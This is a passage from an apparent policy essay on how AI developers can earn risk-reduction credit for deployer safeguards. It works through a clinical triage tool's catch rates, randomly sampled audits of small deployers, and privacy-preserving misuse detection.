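The overall catch rate is 55%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 62%. Using the lower bound, the developer can claim 192 prevented errors. That leaves 208 errors, which is within the limit but five times as many as in the original risk case. The audit also identifies the automatic release as something to fix. If the deployer removed it, clinicians might catch more errors, or the extra work might make them read less carefully, so the developer should repeat the test before claiming any improvement.

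Incident data provides a further check. At a catch rate of 55%, about 180 errors a year should reach patients. If the clinics find 300 patients who needed emergency care soon after the tool clearly misranked them as "routine", either the tool makes more mistakes than the developer thought or the planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

The developer should decide in advance what would make it withdraw the credit. A worse result in a repeat test would reduce the credit, and a new version of the model would require measuring the tool's errors and the clinicians' catch rate again. If the deployer refuses a test, stops supplying its records or lets the tool act on rankings without review, the credit should fall to zero. The estimate then returns to 400 errors, and the developer has to add another safeguard or switch off the triage feature.

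It also has to act quickly. Losing all the benefit of review would mean about 16 more dangerous errors a month. The one-month response time in the example safety case is reasonable against attackers who need months to prepare, but here the harm begins on the first day.

### Can small deployers afford audits?

An audit that costs $10,000 makes no sense for a deployer that pays the developer $5,000 a year. If credit depended on such audits, developers might serve only large companies.

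Random sampling would be much cheaper than auditing every deployer. Suppose a developer has 2,000 small deployers and audits a random 100 of them each year for a total of $1 million, which averages $500 for each of the 2,000. If 60 of the 100 comply, the true share is probably between 50% and 70%, so the developer could cautiously assume that half of all its small deployers comply. Deployers that refuse an audit should count as failures, and deployers with more users should carry more weight. The result describes the group and can't show that any particular deployer is safe, so a deployer whose failure could cause severe harm on its own still needs its own audit.

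Auditing a sample of deployers is better for measuring compliance than for encouraging it. If proper review costs a deployer $30,000 a year and the chance of an audit is 5%, the penalty for failing would have to exceed $600,000 to make cheating unprofitable. Losing access would cost few small deployers that much. The developer could add cheap automated checks for every deployer, such as a monthly count of how many answers a clinician opened before release.

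### Can audits respect privacy?

Much of the evidence needed to check a triage tool can be gathered without reading patients' messages. Planted errors use invented patients, and a count of how many rankings were opened contains no medical information. An auditor might need to see a few real records to confirm that the counts are accurate, but could do so at the clinic without copying them.

Misuse is harder to investigate this way because the evidence is often in the conversations. OpenAI previewed a partial solution, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026), automated software looks for patterns across related requests and sends OpenAI only a limited signal about the type of activity. The customer can investigate using its own records and share them in an appeal. The Indian Express'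 *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* notes that OpenAI had given few details about the system or how it would handle false alarms.

Like Anthropic's scheme for customer-held records, OpenAI's system justifies more credit against intruders than against dishonest customers. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) quotes the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia, who argues that keeping no data shifts the burden of investigation to the customer. He thinks such a system is feasible but difficult to verify. A developer could verify part of it by planting violations in test accounts and counting the signals it receives, without reading real customers' conversations.

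If a developer protects users' privacy by promising not to look at certain traffic, it loses evidence about that traffic. It should therefore give itself less credit for enforcement there and rely more on safeguards that block requests as they arrive.

### Does zero credit discourage enforcement?

A developer may see little reason to pay for investigators if their work never lowers its risk estimate. This is a strong objection to a rule that gives usage policies no credit regardless of the evidence, like the one Europe once applied to warnings on medical devices. It is much weaker against a rule that gives no credit until the developer produces evidence, because the developer can earn credit by measuring what its investigators achieve. Developers also have other reasons to enforce their policies, including the law and their reputations.

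Partial credit rewards a developer at each stage, but the credit given before an audit has to be low. The triage developer could claim 72 prevented errors before the audit and 192 afterwards, so it gained by paying for the audit. If it had started with 200, the same audit would have lowered its credit by 8, and it would have been better off without one.
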